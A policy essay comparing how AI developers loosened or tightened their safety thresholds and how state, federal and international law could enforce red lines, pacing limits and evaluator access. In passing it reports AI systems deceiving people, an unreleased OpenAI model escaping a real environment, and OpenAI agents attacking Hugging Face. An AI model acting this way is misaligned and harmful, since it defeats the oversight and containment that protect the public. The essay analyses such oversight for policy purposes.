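| Anthropic, March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that substantially help moderately resourced states develop weapons | Tighter |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| xAI, August 2025 | Dropped a commitment to outside testing of safeguards and changed "would" to "may" throughout | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Removed a twofold speed-up as its example of substantially accelerated AI research, and let comparisons with competitors justify a release | Looser |
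| Anthropic, May 2026 | Lowered the harm that counts for new biological and chemical weapons, but raised the help a model must give | Mixed |

In May 2025, Anthropic relaxed a standard eight days before it activated the ASL-3 protections. The company explained that novices were much more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through a theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. That is plausible, but Karnofsky has also said that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. When a company relaxes a standard just before having to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the company corrected a mistake or avoided a failure.

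Anthropic's threshold for new weapons in its first version 3 policy required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, so the rule covers more weapons. But the model must now be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to help significantly. A model that greatly helps a team without replacing its specialist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

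Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, while Anthropic publishes a log of its changes with reasons for them. In 2024 the log also listed Anthropic's lapses, such as a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexible rules. Publishing reasons is the better practice because readers can dispute a reason only if they know it, but it does not stop a company from loosening its rules every time they become inconvenient.

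### Lines that people would once have drawn

A series of small revisions can take a company far from where it began, even if each has a sensible explanation. As a remedy, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes acting as though people had written commitments several years ago and doing whatever those would have required. It argues that someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share their goals, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. AI models have since done all of these things or come very close. Because nobody knows which mitigations are appropriate, the paper argues that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on them and the companies have put them in place.

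The argument is right about how people get used to things. In 2020, an escape from a toy environment would have alarmed many researchers, but by August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from a real environment, and the company later resumed training. The argument is also right that action should not wait for proof when a system looks potentially dangerous.

Its weakness is that the author draws the lines today, knowing which ones models have crossed. People in 2020 might just as easily have drawn lines that turned out to be harmless to cross. Anthropic drew such a line in 2023, a threshold for self-replication, and downgraded it a year later. A line at "some ability to act as an agent" would now cover a program that books a train ticket. An imagined commitment also lacks a threat model, so nobody can check whether the danger behind it was real.

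The argument is much stronger for thresholds that companies actually set. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, from August, no longer included them. Anthropic replaced its threshold for automating a junior researcher's work in the same month that it reported it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed that threshold.

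A company that removes a threshold could keep testing new models against it for, say, two years, and publish the results beside those for the replacement threshold. If a model crossed the old threshold, the company would not have to pause, and it could still argue that the threshold had been set in the wrong place, but it would have to admit that the model had crossed it.

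## Turning the instruments into enforceable law

A company cannot remove a threshold that a legislature has written into law, but a binding law can still leave most of the decisions to the company. Under a voluntary policy, a developer sets the threshold, tests its models against it, decides whether a model has crossed it, and imposes the consequence. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, it had written the threshold, made the forecasts behind the announcement, judged that they were enough, and decided what to do next. METR helped with the measurements, but only because Anthropic gave it access.

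Taking away one of these powers may achieve little if the developer keeps the others. A government that can block a release but sees only the developer's own test results may not know when to block one. If nobody has to act on their findings, independent testers who find a serious danger can do no more than publicise it. Even a regulator that tests models and can block them has no reason to step in if the developer has set the line so high that no model reaches it.

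### What California and New York require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must:

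- publish a safety framework that sets out its thresholds for catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

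The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act is law too, but its duties start on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers to publish frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the harm must come from a single incident. The definition identifies which harms a developer should assess but doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for them, so neither law sets its own level of unacceptable risk. Neither law lets officials stop a release because a model is dangerous. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the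 release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban.

Suppose a company's framework forbids releasing a model that gives novices more than a 10 per cent chance of making a certain weapon. Tests put the figure at 12 per cent, and the company releases the model anyway. California can then sue it for breaking its own framework. If the company had written 15 per cent, the same release would have been legal. It could also have raised the limit to 15 per cent before the release without the state's approval, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days.

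The penalty is also small. A $1 million fine is 0.01 per cent of the $10 billion that a pause cost the company in the earlier example. SB 53 still improves on a voluntary promise, because a large developer that skips an assessment it promised now risks a lawsuit as well as criticism. But the law mainly makes companies honest about their thresholds and does little to make those thresholds strict.

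### Three federal proposals

The federal government began 2026 without a comparable law. In June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The White House has since become more demanding. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

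Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals that were before Congress in early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, would have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also have overridden state AI laws, but in return it offered a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

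#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the original FRONTIER Act, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards. The July version has three tiers of developer, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Developer | Condition | Main duties |
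|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A published framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

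These tiers depend on money and computing power, so a company can move up a tier without building anything more dangerous. The developer still sets its own risk thresholds. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write minimum requirements for the frameworks, and the verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets an unusual standard for mitigation, which is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $100 billion. If its benefits were twice as large, it could pass with nearly a 4 per cent chance of the same damage. The standard therefore permits the most risk from the most valuable models, and it doesn't require that the people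 who bear the risk receive the benefits.

The bill is also unclear about the baseline for marginal risk. One clause covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", which could exclude help that a competitor's public chatbot already gives. Another excludes information only if people can find it in a source "other than a foundation model". The second clause is better because it keeps one company's careless release from lowering the standard for the next.

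The strongest part of the bill is its emergency power. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order.

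Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, much like the "then" part of an if-then commitment. But an if-then commitment keeps a model off the market until the safeguards are ready, whereas an emergency order expires unless the government acts again. Anthropic took about seven and a half months to reach its goal for finding jailbreaks. A provisional order, a final order and one renewal in succession would last almost exactly that long (45 + 90 + 90 = 225 days). If the work took longer, the government would need another finding.

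A company that broke an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's other main rules. At that rate, the penalties would take 1,000 days to reach the $10 billion cost of a pause. Wilful violations are also crimes, which would probably deter executives more than the fines.

Most duties would start late. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one being licensed. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the first licence followed as soon as the rules were due, the verifiers might not start until mid-2028. Even that may be optimistic. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates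 the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions, and that office would then have to meet all these deadlines.

#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. A developer's plan to release an advanced model would trigger a requirement to get the regulator's approval. Independent organisations would do the evaluations. In September, Schiff had called for truly independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

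The FRONTIER Act's emergency power requires the Secretary to justify stopping a model, whereas a licensing law normally requires the developer to justify releasing it. If tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, it will probably go on sale under the FRONTIER Act but would normally be held back under a licensing law. This difference matters more than the size of any fine, because test results for biological weapons have usually been ambiguous. However, a licence that covers only release would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

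#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline in November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

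In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. In that time, effective compute would rise 27-fold at the normal rate of ninefold a year, or 729-fold if growth were twice as fast (81-fold a year). Hashim regards the delay as the draft's biggest problem. Congress could shorten it by making companies' existing thresholds temporary law until the regulator had written its own.

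The table shows who would hold the four powers. It includes the EU AI Act, under which developers that sign the Code of Practice define their own tiers, but the European Commission can intervene.

| Law or bill | Sets the line | Tests the model | Decides that it has crossed | Imposes the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer; the state can only penalise violations |
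| EU AI Act, with the Code | Developer | Developer, often with outside evaluators | Developer first; the Commission can disagree | The Commission can fine the developer or restrict the model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer, within federal minimum requirements | Developer; a licensed verifier checks the largest | Developer; the Secretary of Commerce in an emergency | Developer; the Secretary in an emergency |
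| MONITOR Act | Regulator, through its terms for approval | Independent verifiers | Regulator | Regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government | Government evaluators | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |

### Speed limits

A threshold stops a model that has reached a certain level, while a speed limit restricts how fast a company may get there. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), made speed limits one of five principles for a federal law in November. They are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement without human involvement. The other principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, and a managed pace for frontier AI as a whole.

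Amodei had explained the reasons two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. He did not propose to halt training, and in November he still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

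The SAFE AI Act draft would turn this idea into law. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources that go into developing them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" and so, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

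Suppose the limit were ninefold growth in effective compute a year, which is the normal rate. A company moving twice as fast would either have to slow down from the start or reach the limit in six months and stop improving its models for the other six. The limit would work even if nobody knew which capability was dangerous, because it would give people more time to test models and build safeguards.

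Measuring the speed of progress is difficult, however. If the legal limit were twice the earlier rate, METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, could not show whether the company had complied. Limits on inputs, such as a cap on the computing power that AI agents may use for unsupervised research, are easier to check. An inspector can see computing use in a company's records as the work happens, while capability scores show an acceleration only months later. If companies set their own limits, the regulator needs the power to reject any that are too loose.

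Companies have reasons to want such a law. Amodei notes that some agreements between them about the pace of AI development would be legally difficult without government support. A statute would also bind a company that would rather race, while a voluntary agreement binds only the companies that join it.

### What company proposals leave out

OpenAI also wants binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based" federal regulation and pointed to OpenAI's June blueprint, which would require CAISI to evaluate models before release and would override state laws.

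The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed the blueprint provision by provision and found that it relies on methods and definitions that don't exist yet. No agreed methods exist for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and the blueprint leaves CAISI to develop them later with the companies it would measure. The blueprint also doesn't define "severe risk", the term that determines when several duties apply. The Institute compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies had to report.

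Under the blueprint, CAISI also could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI didn't finish its evaluation by a deadline. If CAISI could evaluate ten models a year and companies released 15, five would legally go on sale without a completed evaluation.

The order in which the parts of a law take effect also matters. Congress can cancel state laws with one sentence, but evaluations take years to develop, so canceling the state laws immediately would leave a gap before the federal rules worked. The institute's critique is convincing on this point, and it applies equally to the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from adding new duties up to 18 months before its own took effect.

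Anthropic's June proposal addresses part of the critique. It would have the government block or reverse deployments that fail mandatory tests, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

A draft bill that Anthropic reportedly gave to lawmakers in October was narrower. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the government could act only against imminent catastrophic risks, with a trigger of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and in effect only the Commerce Department could stop a model. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) objected that technology firms would be dictating how many deaths are acceptable.

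California and New York use the same figures in their laws, without much controversy, to determine which risks a company must assess and report. Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may intervene, so the government could not use this power against a model likely to kill 40 people. A low number of deaths is a reasonable trigger for a report, but it should not be a minimum for government action.

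### Fixed numbers or a regulator's judgement

When a statute sets a number, companies know in advance what the law requires, and more lobbying doesn't change it. A regulator can update its rules as models change, but it can also give in to pressure. Most of the proposals therefore use both, which leaves the question of which decisions belong in the statute.

The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations shows how quickly a fixed number can go out of date. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would only let the Under Secretary raise the figure, which is the wrong direction because training keeps getting more efficient. Ruling out a lower figure protects small companies from a regulator that might keep extending its reach, but the revenue and spending conditions already protect them from most of the duties.

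*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) offers a better design. The law would cover every developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a regulator could add models between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> case by case, for instance if they showed signs of modifying themselves. This design follows American banking law. Congress set the size at which banks must undergo stress tests, which simulate a financial crisis, and later let the Federal Reserve decide whether to apply stricter rules to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets.

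Banks once wrote their own stress-test scenarios, as AI companies now write their own thresholds. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve began writing common scenarios, though banks could still use their own models to calculate the effects. AI law could divide the work similarly. The regulator would choose the threat models and the required result, and the developers, who know their systems best, would help run the tests.

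Ayobami also suggests defining each risk level by examples of what a model can do. One example at the third of four levels is a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic replaced a threshold much like this one in February 2026. If the example had been law, Anthropic would have needed the regulator's agreement to drop it. But a statute written in 2023 might have included Anthropic's early threshold for self-replication, which the company downgraded a year later. Specific capabilities therefore belong in regulations, which an agency can correct without a vote in Congress.

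The agency may correct them in the industry's favour, because it will depend on AI companies for information and many of its experts will have worked for those companies or hope to. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. But a government without its own experts may adopt the companies' standards anyway.

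CAISI's appropriation was only $15 million in June, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), and that month's draft would have authorised $100 million a year. Placing 20 government evaluators in each of five companies, at $400,000 a person, would cost $40 million a year, more than two and a half times CAISI's appropriation. This $40 million is small compared with the $10 billion in AI spending that would put a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

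Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act would rather rely on a market. One of them, in statements collected by Capitol Releases, argues that "freezing" perfect rules in place won't work and that competing verifiers should answer for real-world outcomes. The July bill would revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had approved proved not safe enough, unless the verifier had warned of the problem. This may work for frequent failures, such as successful jailbreaks, but it works badly for rare catastrophes. If a careless verifier approved models that carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years (0.99<sup>10</sup>). Developers would also choose and hire their own verifiers, and might prefer lenient ones.

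The best division would put into the statute the parts that companies most want to weaken: the duty to stop when safeguards are missing, the burden of proof and the start date. A regulator would set the capability thresholds and, as with company policies, should be able to tighten them faster than it can loosen them. The proposed ban on superintelligence leaves far less to a regulator, since Congress would define what nobody may build. That gives the industry less room to bargain later, but an error in the definition would last until Congress agreed to correct it.

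### Lines that cross borders

An American law cannot stop a developer in China from building a model, though it can restrict that developer's access to the American market. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides cited this request when presenting a bill to monitor such research. OpenAI also wants compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop.

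The 2026 talks between the United States and China have not produced such rules, and have set no threshold, test or penalty. At the September summit, the two governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents and further dialogue. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements that followed.

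A shared line based on computing power would be the easiest to verify. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> in a year. The table shows how many H100s a country would have to hide to cross a line within a year, and how much electricity they would draw at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

| Shared limit on training | Chips needed | Power |
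|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | About 7,900 | 11 megawatts |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | About 790 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | About 79 | 110 kilowatts |

Inspectors with sales records and electricity data would have a fair chance of finding 7,900 chips, but 79 would be harder to find because they would fit in a small server room. Many frontier models already stay below the threshold that is easiest to verify. Lowering it to cover them would require the much closer tracking of chips that Scher and colleagues propose in their draft treaty.

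Enforcing a shared red line on capability would require people with access to the models. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about pace, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. If foreign evaluators examined one in five models at random and recognised a violation nine times out of ten, each forbidden model would have an 18 per cent chance of being discovered. A country that built five forbidden models would have a 63 per cent chance of getting caught (1 − 0.82<sup>5</sup>). But evaluators could sample only the models that the country declares, so they would still need the chip records to look for hidden ones.

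Neither government is likely to let the other's experts study its best models, because those experts could learn how to copy them. The two countries could instead agree on a set of tests, have domestic evaluators run them, and let the other side watch the procedure without seeing the weights or training methods. Inspectors would have to confirm that the tested model was the one in use, for example by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the tested and deployed weights. Even two American companies find it hard to agree on what to measure, as Kaplan and Pachocki's dispute over perplexity shows.

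It may be easier to begin with allies. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Great American AI Act would have directed federal agencies to form "alliances or coalitions" with allied governments on research and technical standards. Countries that shared a test could accept one another's results and require it of any developer that wanted to sell to their citizens. That would give a Chinese company a commercial reason to comply, but would not affect a model that China kept for its own use.

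The incident hotline could also do more if both governments agreed on what they must report. A rule might require a call within 24 hours whenever a model escapes a restricted environment and reaches computers in the other country. The affected country could often use its own records to check whether the other had complied, without inspecting the other's laboratories.
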